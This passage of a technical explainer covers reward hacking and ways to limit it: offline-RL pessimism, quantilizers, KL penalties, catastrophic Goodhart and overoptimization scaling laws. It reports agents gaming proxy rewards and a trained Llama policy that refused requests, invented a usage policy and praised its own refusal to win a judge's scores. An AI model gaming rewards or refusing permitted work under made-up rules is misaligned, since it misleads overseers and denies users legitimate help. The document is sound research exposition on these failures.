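Some of the successes look less impressive against the same control, which combines the true reward with the deletions. On hopper data from a random policy, ATAC scored 5.6 with the true reward alone and between 18.4 and 30.5 with the wrong ones. It scored 18.8 in the control, so the deletions accounted for much of the improvement. On the mediocre hopper data, ATAC scored 88.1 in the control and still did slightly better with the wrong rewards.

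The Meta-World results depend on a similar choice. In the original benchmark, successful and failed attempts all last 500 steps, so there is no length bias. The researchers added a terminal flag when the arm reached its goal, so that a success counts as staying in the data forever, while the records of a failed attempt run out. With this flag, ATAC inserted the peg in 82% of trials under the true reward and in 83% to 92% under the wrong ones, compared with 58% for cloning. Even with the flag, ATAC's success at opening a drawer fell from 72% to 35% when the reward was always zero, and CQL's success at opening a door fell from 82% to 12% or less with every wrong reward.

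### Why broader data make the reward matter more

Collecting data that are as exploratory as possible, as is usually advised, helps the agent find better policies when the reward is right but weakens the protection against a wrong reward. If the reward is zero everywhere, all policies that stay in the data tie for best, and the agent may end up with any of them. The guarantee can then be no better than the worst of these policies. Adding new kinds of behaviour to the dataset can only enlarge this set of policies, so it may weaken the guarantee and cannot improve it.

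Shin and colleagues found this dependence in Maze2D, where the data come from a ball travelling to randomly chosen places. In the medium-sized maze, their agent scored 134.6 with the true reward and 34.5 with every reward set to zero. A random policy scored 44.8. The ball can go almost anywhere and stay within the data, so only the reward identifies the destination.

This has made D4RL's locomotion data a poor test of learned rewards, because an agent may do well whatever the reward model has learned. Choi, Jung and colleagues (2024), in *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, therefore built new Meta-World datasets and compared the true reward with the same three wrong ones on each. They then fitted a standard reward model to 500 comparisons between short stretches of recorded behaviour. Agents trained on its scores pressed a button in 9.6% of trials,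 compared with 88.3% for agents trained on the true reward. The rates were 10.3% and 93.4% for closing a box, but 98.1% and 100% for opening a drawer.

The true reward decided every comparison, so these failures are not evidence of human misjudgement. Some of them came from training the reward model too little. When Choi and colleagues trained it for longer, success on the button task rose to 32.9%. Their own method, which ranks many stretches of behaviour in one list, reached 67.2% with the original amount of training. On these data, improving the reward model improved the agent. Researchers continue to avoid D4RL for such tests. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) evaluates its method mainly on exploratory data from another benchmark, explicitly to avoid the survival instinct.

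### When the data contain a successful exploit

The protection against reward hacking comes from which behaviours are in the data, and pessimism only keeps the agent to those behaviours. Suppose the grid-world dataset also has ten episodes in which the agent turns on the spot for all 20 steps, and a faulty reward gives 0.2 per turn. Turning then has a total reward of 4, while the route to the key still has 0.92. With c at 0.1, the count penalties reduce these totals to about 3.4 and 0.7. The data cover every step of both behaviours, so the agent turns on the spot because that still has the higher total.

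Now suppose the recording stops one step early whenever the agent has failed to reach the key. Turning then leads to a state with no recorded continuation, and if the agent assigns such states a low enough value, it goes to the key despite the faulty reward. It does so because the recording rule separates success from failure. Whoever wrote that rule had to know the true goal, so the agent got information about the goal from the length of the recordings instead of from the reward. In the hopper data, fall detection provides the same kind of information.

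An exploit is less likely than a fall to trigger such a rule, because it looks successful by the designers' own measure. If designers use the proxy to decide which episodes to continue or keep, the data will favour exploits. Data from an earlier agent trained on the same proxy can also favour them, and human-written data for language models can contain them. The two conditions for double robustness may then fail together, because the flaw in the reward has also shaped the data.

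Positive bias in a dataset is hard to check for in advance. Li and colleagues propose estimating it by training agents on the three wrong rewards and dividing the best possible return by the worst agent's shortfall. If the best possible score is 100, ATAC's results give about 12 for the mediocre hopper data and 1.7 for the mediocre halfcheetah data. The calculation requires each agent's true return, which designers often cannot measure. The estimate may also overstate the protection, because positive bias is defined by the worst case over a set of rewards, and none of the three tested here targets a particular exploit in the data.

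The constraint also lapses if the agent later trains on new experience. In *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) studied reasoning models that were trained offline and then optimized online. The offline stage used direct preference optimization, which fits a language model to preference pairs while keeping it near a reference policy. The more tightly this stage constrained the model, the more damage reward hacking did later. This ordering held perfectly across the study's conditions, but there were only three. Sahoo and colleagues trace the effect to a loss of variety in the model's responses. These responses lay in a narrow region of the reward model's training data, yet an ensemble of reward models scored them less consistently, and online training exploited that uncertainty faster.

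## How quantilizers limit the use of rare actions

An agent that lowers its estimates of unfamiliar actions still takes the highest-scoring action, so a single remaining error can mislead it. A *quantilizer* instead chooses at random among many high-scoring actions. Jessica Taylor proposed the idea in a 2016 workshop paper while at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies AI safety. As MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes it, the designer supplies a probability distribution over actions, such as how likely a person is to take each one. The quantilizer ranks these actions by the proxy reward and picks at random from the top fraction q, weighted by the distribution.

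The supplied distribution is the reference policy, which the designer has to trust. The fraction q is a share of that policy's total probability, not of the number of actions. At q = 1 the quantilizer imitates the reference policy, and as q approaches zero it becomes a maximizer over the actions the reference policy can take.

Suppose the reference policy has four possible responses to the question about antibiotics for flu, and the reward model overrates only the one that cites an invented study.

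| Response | Reference policy | Proxy reward | True reward | Quantilizer, q = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vague reassurance | 60% | 4 | 4 | 0% |
| Advice to see a doctor | 30% | 5 | 5 | 0% |
| Clear correction | 9% | 8 | 8 | 90% |
| Correction citing an invented study | 1% | 9 | 4 | 10% |

A maximizer always cites the invented study and earns a true reward of 4, which is less than the reference policy's average of 4.66. The quantilizer cites it a tenth of the time and averages 7.6.

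### The bound on hidden costs

An action a has probability p(a) under the reference policy and π(a) under the quantilizer. The quantilizer drops the lower-ranked actions and multiplies the probabilities of the rest by 1/q so that they add up to one. No action can therefore become more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the reference policy, so π(a) ≤ p(a)/q. This also holds for an action that straddles the cut-off, because only part of its probability is kept.

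Now let c(a) be a hidden cost, meaning harm that the proxy leaves out, and assume that it is never negative. Then

Σ π(a) · c(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σ p(a) · c(a)

The quantilizer's expected cost is at most 1/q times that of the reference policy. If q is 0.01 and the reference policy's expected cost is 0.0001, the quantilizer's is at most 0.01. If the only hidden cost is a disaster of cost 1, the reference policy causes a disaster in one of every 10,000 decisions on average, and the quantilizer in at most one of every 100. The bound holds even if nobody knows which actions are costly, and adding more options doesn't loosen it.

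The bound also applies to delegation. An agent that only needs a good enough result might get it by building a maximizer to do the task. MIRI's summary points out that a quantilizer can avoid this if its reference policy very rarely delegates in this way, since the quantilizer can do so at most 1/q times as often.

The assumption that costs are never negative matters a great deal. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) considers a proxy that can also underrate actions. If the proxy overrates the reference policy's actions by at most k on average and underrates no action by more than c, the quantilizer's true reward can fall short of its proxy reward by up to k/q + c(1 − q)/q. With q at 0.01 and k at 0.0001, the first term is 0.01, as before, but if c is 0.1, the second term is 9.9. The second term arises because underrated actions can offset very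 harmful ones in the reference policy's average, and the quantilizer may keep the harmful ones and drop the underrated ones. If there is no limit on how far the proxy can underrate or overrate an action, only exact imitation of the reference policy has any guarantee.

### Pessimism without an uncertainty estimate

A designer who knows only that hidden harm is never negative might require a rule's expected harm to be at most 1/q times the reference policy's, however the harm is distributed across actions. To meet this requirement, the rule must give each action a probability of at most p(a)/q. If it gave one action more than that, and only that action were harmful, the expected harm would exceed the limit. The quantilizer gets the most expected proxy reward possible within these caps. It gives the top-ranked action as much probability as its cap allows, then does the same for the next action,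 and so on until the probabilities add up to one. No other rule with the same guarantee therefore has a higher expected proxy reward.

The same rule comes out of a pessimistic calculation. Assume that the proxy never underrates an action and that it overrates the reference policy's actions by at most k on average. An action with probability p can then hide an overestimate as large as k/p, so the rarer the action, the larger the error it might conceal. The worst case for a new policy is that the whole error sits on the action whose probability has grown by the largest factor. This gives a lower bound on true reward:

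average proxy reward − k · largest value of π(a)/p(a)

The quantilizer maximizes this bound for some value of q. In the flu example k is 0.05, because the reward model overrates 1% of responses by 5 points. The bound is 4.66 at q = 1, 7.6 at q = 0.1 and 4 at q = 0.01. The quantilizer uses the reference policy's probabilities in place of the visit counts used in offline reinforcement learning, and nobody needs to measure the reward model's uncertainty. But the designer has to guess k or choose q some other way.

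If q is guessed too low, reward hacking returns. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) studies methods that select among a model's sampled responses. It defines hacking by a threshold past which true reward falls while proxy reward and the KL divergence from the reference policy keep rising. In the flu example, the threshold is q = 0.1. Lowering q to 0.05 raises the average proxy reward from 8.1 to 8.2 but reduces the average true reward from 7.6 to 7.2.

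Choosing at random keeps the ratio π(a)/p(a) small. A rule that always takes the same action a raises its probability from p(a) to 1, so the ratio is 1/p(a), even if the rule gives credit for resembling the reference policy. Carey points out that where actions vary continuously, any single action has probability zero under the reference policy, so the possible loss from such a rule has no limit.

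Because the invented study ranks highest, a quantilizer could also discard the top 1% and sample between the 90th and 99th percentiles. This works in the flu example because it leaves only the clear correction. However, it slightly weakens the guarantee against unknown harms. Sampling from 9% of the reference distribution instead of 10% can make an action about 11 times as likely instead of 10, and the harmful actions may be among those that remain. Always taking the action at the 99th percentile would remove the bound entirely, because the choice would no longer be random.

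Discarding the top-scoring actions makes sense if the designer knows something about where the proxy's errors are. A designer who knew the exact distribution of the errors could calculate the best percentile and take the action at that percentile every time. However, small mistakes about the distribution can change the best percentile a lot, and the quantilizer's guarantee holds without any knowledge of the distribution.

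### Where the bound weakens

A quantilizer can multiply the harm the reference policy already does by up to 1/q. Suppose the reference policy causes a disaster, with harm set at 1, in 2% of its decisions. At q = 0.01 the bound on expected harm is 2, which gives no protection because a certain disaster has a harm of only 1. Or suppose 12% of the assistant's ordinary responses flattered the user's mistaken belief and the reward model ranked those responses first. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 would then flatter the user every time. In Carey's version of the assumption, the demonstrations must show any required behaviour that the designer left out of the proxy.

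Good actions may also be too rare to reach. If the reference policy finds a cure for a disease once in a million attempts, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 finds it at most once in 10,000. The quantilizer would find it reliably only if q were about one in a million, and the bound on harm would then be a million times the reference policy's expected cost. How rare the good actions are depends on the choice of reference policy. If the reference policy is people steering a robot by joystick, and they make coffee half the time, a quantilizer with q = 0.25 can pick from their successes, provided the proxy scores these above the failures. If the reference policy is random motor commands, almost no action makes coffee, and q would have to be tiny.

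Prompting a language model has a similar effect. Carey observed in *RyanCarey's Shortform* (2021) that one can treat a model of human text as a quantilizer, with q equal to the probability that a person would write the prompt. If people write a prompt once in a billion texts, a given continuation may be up to a billion times more likely after that prompt than in human text generally, so the guarantee is very weak.

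### Quantilizing steps and quantilizing plans

The bound applies to a single choice. If an agent quantilizes at every step, the ratios multiply, so six steps at q = 0.1 allow it to complete a sequence of actions up to a million times as often as the reference policy does. Suppose a harmful sequence has six actions, and the reference policy takes each one with probability 0.1 after taking the one before. The reference policy completes the sequence in one episode in a million, but the quantilizer completes it in every episode if the proxy ranks the harmful action first at each step.

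The agent can instead rank whole plans and pick from the best tenth, which keeps the ratio at 10. Sampling ten six-step plans takes 60 sampled actions, the same number as sampling ten actions at each of six steps, but it gives weaker selection. To select as strongly as six separate choices do, the agent would have to sample about a million whole plans.

A small example suggests that quantilizing choices separately earns more reward almost entirely because it loosens the bound. Suppose an agent picks two numbers between 0 and 1, the proxy is their sum, and the reference policy picks both uniformly. With q at 0.125, quantilizing over pairs gives an average sum of 1.67 and limits expected harm to 8 times that of the reference policy. Quantilizing each number separately raises the average to 1.875, but the limit rises to 64 times. Quantilizing over pairs could also average 1.875 if q were lowered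 to about 0.018, with a limit of 57 times.

Choosing each action separately is safer if the hidden costs add up and each step's cost depends only on that step's action. The total cost is then at most 1/q times the reference policy's, however many steps there are. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends quantilization to multi-step problems under an assumption of this kind and gives a polynomial-time algorithm, so the computation is not fundamentally harder than ordinary optimization.

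The assumption can fail badly. Suppose a trading program makes a million decisions to buy or sell one share, each harmless on its own and 50% likely under the reference policy. If another computer records the decisions as ones and zeros and runs the result as a program, the right sequence of trades could launch malicious software. The trading program can produce that sequence by only doubling the probability of each decision, from 50% to 100%, even though the reference policy would practically never produce it.

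### Is a quantilizer as dangerous as it is powerful?

Adam Jermyn, in *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, doubts that quantilizing adds much to the model it samples from. Jermyn considers what seems the natural way to build a quantilizer, which is to train a generative model on human behaviour, prompt it with a task, draw many outputs and keep one of the best. With one draw, the system is about as safe and capable as a person. More draws make it more capable only by finding outputs less likely under the trusted distribution, and the guarantee weakens at the same rate. The model might portray a more brilliant biologist than any now alive, or a deceptive AI pretending to be one.

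Jermyn also considers the method inefficient. Quantilizing gains log(1/q) bits of optimization and requires about 1/q samples. A hundred samples therefore yield fewer than 7 bits, and a million yield about 20. A developer would probably gain more by training a larger model for longer.

One reader replied that quantilizers are meant to be safer than systems that aren't generative models, in cases where the training distribution is safe and mild filtering is enough, and that they were never meant to make generative models themselves safer. The reader thought the statistical trade-off mattered less than whether the distribution was safe to begin with, and suggested that training a second model on the filtered outputs might avoid the extra sampling.

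Another reader argued that the guarantee fails unless the hidden harm from each action has an upper limit, and Jermyn doubted that useful limits exist. The proof only requires the reference policy's average harm to be small, so a rare action can still be arbitrarily harmful. That average is hard to check when it depends on disasters nobody has seen.

A smaller q weakens the guarantee, as Jermyn says, but power and danger need not rise equally. In the flu example, q = 0.1 makes both the clear correction and the invented study ten times more likely, yet the average true reward rises by almost 3 points because good responses outnumber bad ones near the top of the ranking. If the proportions were reversed, the same q would do harm. Taylor also proposed "targeted impact", which according to MIRI's summary requires low impact only in a restricted domain and so might avoid some of the trade-off,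 but Jermyn could not see where the improvement came from.

### Quantilizing with corrupted rewards

The relative number of good and bad options is also central to *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017), which studies agents that see the wrong reward in some states. In one example, a household robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and gives it the maximum reward. If any kind of corruption is possible, the robot cannot tell whether the reward for showering or the one for baking cakes is false. The paper proves that in this situation every agent's worst-case regret is at least half the largest possible.

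Their quantilizer, unlike Taylor's, has no model of human behaviour to sample from. It visits every state, lists those with an observed reward of at least δ, picks one at random and stays there. The guarantee assumes that the agent can reach any state and remain in it. It also assumes that high rewards are common, with at least half the states having a true reward of 0.5 or more, at least a tenth having 0.9 or more, and so on.

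If 0.1% of states are corrupt, the best threshold is about 0.968. At least 3.2% of states have a true reward that high, so the chance of picking a corrupt one is at most about 3.2%. The agent's average true reward is then at least 0.968 × 0.968, or about 0.94, so its regret is at most about 0.06. Under the same conditions, ordinary reinforcement learning agents can have a regret close to 1.

Sampling from high-reward policies instead of high-reward states would work less well. If many policies lead to the same corrupt state, most of the high-reward policies may exploit it. Everitt and colleagues therefore require the candidate policies to collect their rewards from separate sets of states. They call the algorithm unsuitable for practical use, and its bound is weak when agents spend much of their time travelling between rewards.

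They tested the simple version in a grid of 25 tiles. One corrupt tile shows a reward of 1 but is worth nothing, while one, two or four goal tiles are worth 0.9 and empty tiles 0.1. The comparison agents were Q-learning, which nearly always takes the action it values most, and a softmax variant that favours higher-valued actions less strictly. Each agent did 100 runs of a million steps, with these average true rewards:

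| Goal tiles | Q-learning | Softmax | Quantilizer, δ = 0.2 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.38 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.77 |

Q-learning settled on the corrupt tile. Like the quantilizer, the softmax agent acted randomly, but it did little better than Q-learning, so randomness alone is not a defence. The quantilizer's results varied widely between runs because an agent that picks the corrupt tile stays there.

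An even choice among the rewarding tiles would average 0.60 with two goal tiles and 0.72 with four, and the quantilizer's averages are close to those values. With one goal tile, an even choice would average 0.45, but two of the three quantilizers fell far short of that. All three thresholds admit the same tiles, so the definition of a quantilizer doesn't explain the shortfall.

### Imitating the best demonstrations

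Carey tested quantilizers on human demonstrations. The method ranks the demonstrations by the proxy, keeps the top fraction q and trains a network to imitate those. Carey compared it with imitating all the demonstrations and with reinforcement learning on the proxy.

The first of the three tasks was to drive a car out of a valley quickly, and the proxy was distance to the right. In the second, a hopping robot had to stay up and move forward, and the proxy was how far it leaned forward at the ankle. The third was a pinball game. The proxy was the score, and the true reward was the score minus a penalty for trapping the ball between two bumpers, where it can bounce indefinitely.

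The reinforcement learning agents exploited the proxy in all three tasks. The car stayed on the right-hand hill without going to the finish, the hopping robot leaned forward and fell over, and the pinball agent trapped the ball. The quantilizers earned more true reward than these agents in every task. Compared with imitating all the demonstrations, they did clearly better only with the hopping robot, at q = 0.01, and somewhat worse in the other two tasks. The theory gave a guarantee only in pinball, because there the proxy could overrate behaviour but never underrate it.

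The hopping robot improved because people who made it lean further forward also tended to make it hop better, so ranking by the proxy selected better demonstrations. The amount of data may have mattered too, since the top 1% comes to about 38 demonstrations for the robot, nine for the car and four for pinball. The guarantee applies to sampling exactly from the best demonstrations, whereas a network trained on a few of them can produce actions that none of them contain.

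As of December 2024, *Quantilization*, a reference page on the forum LessWrong, still described the quantilizer as more a theoretical tool than a practical design. But with a language model, developers can approximate one simply by sampling a batch of responses and picking at random from the highest-scoring ones. Best-of-N, which developers already use, returns the top response instead and can make any response at most N times as likely as it would be in a single sample.

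## What a KL penalty does in language-model training, and what it permits

A quantilizer caps how much more likely any response can become than it was under the original model. Developers who train language models by reinforcement learning more often use a KL penalty, which lets a response become much more likely if its proxy reward is high enough to outweigh the penalty. The penalty for making a response likely is only slightly larger for responses that were rarer under the original model, which limits the protection it gives.

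### The objective and its solution

For a given prompt, training looks for the policy π that maximizes

average of r(y) over π − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here r(y) is the proxy reward of response y, π_ref is the reference policy, and β is the penalty per nat of divergence. The KL divergence is the average of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over responses y sampled from π.

The solution takes a few lines of algebra. Define a new policy

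π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(y) = β · log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β · log Z. If we put this expression in place of r(y), the objective becomes

β · log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term is the same for every policy. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two policies are identical, so the best choice is π = π*. The ideal result of training is therefore the reference policy with each response's probability multiplied by exp(r/β) and then rescaled. One extra point of proxy reward multiplies a response's odds by e^(1/β), which is 2.7 when β is 1 and about 55 when β is 0.25.

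The four responses to the flu question in the quantilizer example show the effect. The reward model gives 8 points to the clear correction and 9 to the correction that cites an invented study, although the true reward of the second is only 4.

| β | KL divergence (nats) | Average proxy reward | Average true reward | Share citing the invented study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0 | 4.71 | 4.66 | 1% |
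| 2 | 0.37 | 6.00 | 5.68 | 6% |
| 1 | 1.51 | 7.57 | 6.62 | 19% |
| 0.5 | 2.66 | 8.43 | 6.19 | 45% |
| 0.25 | 3.89 | 8.86 | 4.57 | 86% |

As β falls, the true reward rises to a peak of about 6.7 when β is near 0.8, then drops below its starting value, while the proxy reward keeps rising. The quantilizer with q = 0.1 did better here than any value of β, with a true reward of 7.6 at a divergence of 2.3 nats. It keeps the odds between the clear correction and the invented study at 9 to 1, as in the reference policy, while the exponential weighting shifts them towards whichever has the higher proxy reward. If the top-ranked response had been the best one, the exponential weighting would have done better.

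### What a rare behaviour costs

Suppose a kind of behaviour has probability p under the reference policy, and training makes it certain. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) prove in *RL's Razor* that, of all the policies that always show the behaviour, the closest to the reference in KL divergence is the one that drops every response without the behaviour and keeps the relative probabilities of the rest. Each remaining response becomes 1/p times as likely, so the log-ratio is log(1/p) for all of them, and the divergence is therefore also log(1/p).

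Making a behaviour certain produces a KL divergence of log(1/p), where p is the reference model's probability of that behaviour. This is 13.8 nats for a behaviour that appears once in a million responses and 27.6 nats, only twice as much, for one that appears once in a trillion. A chi-squared penalty would be about a million times larger for the rarer behaviour than for the more common one. If β is 0.1, the KL penalty for making the one-in-a-million behaviour certain is 1.4 points of proxy reward, so an exploit that rare is worth adopting if it gains more than that over the policy's other options. For an exploit that already appears in 12% of responses, like the flattery in the quantilizer example, the penalty is only 0.2 points. The reference model's probabilities may differ from those of the people it imitates.

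An exploit used only occasionally adds even less to the KL divergence, because the divergence is an average over the trained policy's responses. Raising a behaviour's probability from one in a million to one in a thousand adds about 0.006 nats. A response's total divergence can also be hard to notice when a developer looks at single tokens, the word fragments that a model produces, because the total is the sum of the divergences at each token. A total of 13.8 nats over a 500-token response averages less than 0.03 nats per token.

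Even so, staying close in KL divergence can limit the damage from a wrong reward. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, use a standard inequality to bound the proxy's average error, where the error of a response is the absolute difference between its proxy reward and its true reward. For any positive number λ,

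average error over π ≤ (1/λ) · [KL(π ‖ π_ref) + log(average of exp(λ · error) over π_ref)]

In the flu example at β = 1, the tightest version of this bound is 2.4 points, and the actual average error is 0.95. The last term depends only on the reference policy, so training cannot increase it. But nobody can compute it without knowing the true reward. And if very large errors are not exponentially rare under the reference policy, the term is infinite for every λ, and the bound places no limit on the average error.

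### Rare but enormous errors

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) show that the protection can then fail completely. They write the proxy reward as the true reward plus an error and ask how quickly large errors become rare. An error is *heavy-tailed* if the chance that it exceeds t shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential as t grows, and *light-tailed* otherwise. Normally distributed errors are light-tailed.

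Suppose the chance of an error above t is 1/t² under the reference policy. An error above a million then has a probability of one in a trillion. Let a new policy act exactly like the reference policy 99.9% of the time, and use the remaining 0.001 of its probability on responses with errors above a million. These add at least 1,000 to the average proxy reward. The divergence is about

0.001 · log(0.001 / 10⁻¹²) − 0.001 ≈ 0.02 nats

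If all true rewards lie within a range of 10 points, the average true reward has changed by at most 0.01.

A still more extreme policy gets a higher proxy reward with a smaller divergence. Moving a probability of 0.0001 onto errors above a billion adds at least 100,000 to the average proxy reward, with a divergence of about 0.003 nats. Moving ever smaller probabilities onto ever larger errors makes the average proxy reward grow without limit while the divergence shrinks towards zero. Kwa and colleagues prove that such policies exist for every heavy-tailed error distribution with a finite average. The penalized objective then has no maximum, however large β is, because the constant Z in the formula for π* is infinite. If the true reward is light-tailed, its average must return to the reference policy's as the divergence vanishes. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome *catastrophic Goodhart*,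 after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

When errors are light-tailed, a small divergence can raise the average error only slightly. If errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, a divergence of 0.02 nats can raise the average error by at most 0.2, and raising it by 1,000 would take half a million nats. Suppose the true reward is also normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, independently of the error. The optimal policy then raises the average true reward and the average error by 1/β each. Half of any gain in the proxy is a gain in true reward, so weakening the penalty always increases the average true reward. Kwa and colleagues show more generally that if the error and the true reward are light-tailed and independent, and the true reward has no upper limit, the average true reward can rise without limit as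 β approaches zero.

Whether the error is independent of the true reward matters as much as how heavy the tails are. In one of the paper's examples, the true reward is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the proxy is exact except for responses with true rewards between −1 and 1, where the error has a standard deviation of 2. All the tails are light, and the error averages zero at every level of true reward. But a very high proxy score is far more likely to come from a mediocre response with a large error than from an excellent response without one. Strong selection for the proxy score therefore picks responses whose true reward is no higher than 1.

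The same problem arises when optimization consists of keeping only the responses whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold, as a quantilizer does. If the error is independent of the true reward and sufficiently heavier-tailed, the average true reward falls back to the reference policy's average as the threshold rises. A quantilizer with a fixed q still has its bound on hidden costs, but as q shrinks, it eventually selects almost entirely for error.

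The theorem shows that such policies exist, but not that training will find one. In the example above, a training run that sampled ten million responses from the reference policy would have about one chance in 100,000 of drawing an error above a million, and a reward that large would stand out in the logs. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that the proxy reward and the divergence both grow during training. They are more worried about systems that adjust β to hold the divergence at a target. If the divergence is fixed, a policy can increase its proxy reward by making its hacks more severe, and offset this by hacking less often or by giving up some quality in its other responses. Once the proxy reward is very large, the reward lost by giving up quality is tiny by comparison.

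A designer can rule out unlimited proxy rewards by clipping the score or using a bounded scale. This is harmless when the score is only a rough measure of quality, but it is a mistake when the true stakes are heavy-tailed, as with the profits of a trading program. Clipping can give a large loss and a ruinous one the same reward, which leaves the program no incentive to prefer the smaller loss.

To find out whether current reward models have heavy tails, Kwa and colleagues tested two open ones, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and used the larger one to score 16,000 texts written by a chat model. The scores looked light-tailed, except the larger model's scores on random tokens, which were ambiguous. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. The best one they found was so improbable that using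 it 1% of the time would add about 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average score by only about 0.02.

These results suggest that the errors are light-tailed too, since a heavy-tailed error would normally make the total score heavy-tailed. Heavy-tailed errors are still possible, because 16,000 samples contain little information about events rarer than one in 16,000, and the search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences. If the errors were light-tailed and independent of true reward, more optimization should always have helped, but earlier experiments found that true reward eventually falls. Kwa and colleagues think the errors are probably not independent, and that features that earn undeserved reward also tend to make responses worse.

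### The 2022 scaling laws

Gao, Schulman and Hilton at OpenAI ran the best-known of those experiments, reported in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Measuring true reward throughout training would have required an enormous number of human judgements, so they replaced the humans with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its score as the true reward. They used the gold model to label 100,000 pairs of responses and trained proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of these labels. They then optimized language models from the GPT-3 series against the proxies, using either best-of-N or reinforcement learning.

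In both cases the gold score rose and then fell while the proxy score went on rising. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, these curves fitted the gold score's change from its starting value:

- best-of-N: d · (a − b · d)
- reinforcement learning: d · (a − b · log d)

The constants a and b depend on the proxy. According to the formulas, the gold score under best-of-N returns to its starting value when the divergence is four times what it was when the score peaked. Under reinforcement learning, this happens at about 7.4 times the divergence at the peak. The researchers chose the best-of-N formula from data up to N = 1,000, a divergence of about 6 nats, and it then correctly predicted the results up to N = 60,000, or about 10 nats.

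For one riddle, "What is full of holes but still holds water?", best-of-10 selected "A sponge", while best-of-100 selected an answer about a tornado full of sharp debris. The proxy score rose from 0.23 to 0.90 and the gold score fell from 0.48 to −0.34. Results for a single question are noisy, however, and best-of-30,000 selected a pothole, with a gold score of 0.55.

Larger proxies and more data delayed and reduced the decline. A policy with 6 billion parameters peaked at nearly the same divergence as one with 1.2 billion, though the comparison covered only those two sizes. Reinforcement learning used far more divergence than best-of-N to reach the same proxy score, so the same number of nats can correspond to very different amounts of optimization. Gao and colleagues also point out that a small, targeted change could alter behaviour substantially within a small KL budget.

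Gao and colleagues used no KL penalty in their main reinforcement learning runs. In a separate experiment, they varied the penalty while keeping the reward model and policy size fixed. At a given distance from the starting policy, the gold score was the same whatever the penalty. A stronger penalty made training settle at a shorter distance, which had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early. It also raised the proxy score at any given distance, widening the gap between proxy and gold. They warn that these findings may be sensitive to their training settings.

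The algebra explains why a penalty might have this effect. The policy π* has the highest proxy reward of any policy at its distance from the reference policy, and the calculation does not use the true reward. Choosing β sets a point on the curve. This can prevent a decline if the designer knows roughly where the peak is, but it does not raise the peak.

The test was also fairly favourable to staying close to familiar actions. The gold model's labels were correct by definition, so the proxies could not inherit mistakes from human annotators. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to the proxies' failures outside their training distribution, where pessimism should help most.

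The models are now old, but the curves have held up in other settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also describes results from direct preference optimization and similar methods, which train no separate reward model, with GPT-4's judgments in place of the gold score. A simple quadratic in d fitted about as well. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that the original study did not find an explicit law for how the curve depends on the amount of preference data.

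### Penalties against a language-model judge

Developers now often prompt a language model to judge responses. Liu, Yu and colleagues (March 2026) repeated the 2022 design with such judges in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. Their gold standard was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight reasoning model that scored responses from 0 to 9. They trained smaller judges to predict its scores, then trained policies against those judges.

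The experiments used *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), a common algorithm that samples several responses to each prompt and compares their scores. Training makes a response more likely if it scores above the group's average, and the size of the increase depends on how many standard deviations above the average it is. By default there was no KL penalty. When the judge gave a score without reasoning first, every policy ended up hacking it. Most reached the maximum score of 9 from the training judge, while their scores from the gold judge collapsed. Larger judges delayed the collapse but did not prevent it.

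The researchers then tested whether a KL penalty would help. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model against the largest of these judges, which had 14 billion parameters, using penalty weights of 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. The policies showed similar reward hacking at every weight.

A rough calculation suggests why. If the scores in a group have a standard deviation of about one point, a weight of 0.1 subtracts about 0.1 points for each nat of KL divergence. An exploit that gains 5 points can then offset the penalty on 50 nats, which is enough to make a behaviour certain even if the reference policy would show it only once in 5 × 10²¹ responses. At a weight of 0.001, the penalty hardly matters. A large enough weight would surely have prevented the hacking, but by the same reasoning it would also have prevented most of the improvement that training is meant to produce.

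Policies trained against judges that reasoned before scoring earned high scores even from the gold judge. Progress was slow until somewhere between 700 and 1,000 training steps, when scores rose quickly. The Llama policy had learned to refuse the request, invent a usage policy that forbade it, and add a note praising the refusal, and it did this in all of the more than 100 examples the researchers inspected. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, a public benchmark graded by GPT-4.1, this policy scored 89.6%, ahead of several much stronger models.

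An ordinary assistant would almost never write such a response, so this exploit was very unfamiliar. Liu, Yu and colleagues did not test a KL penalty against it, but the example shows that a gold judge is only a proxy. If the researchers had relied on its scores, they would have concluded that the reasoning judges had solved the problem.

### Why some recipes dropped the penalty

Many developers of reasoning models stopped using the penalty in 2025. These models learn to solve mathematics and programming problems, and their reward usually comes from checking the final answer or running the code. The original version of GRPO included a KL penalty towards a reference policy. *DAPO* (2025), an openly published training system, left it out, and *UloRL* (2025), a method for training on very long outputs, followed *DAPO* in omitting it.

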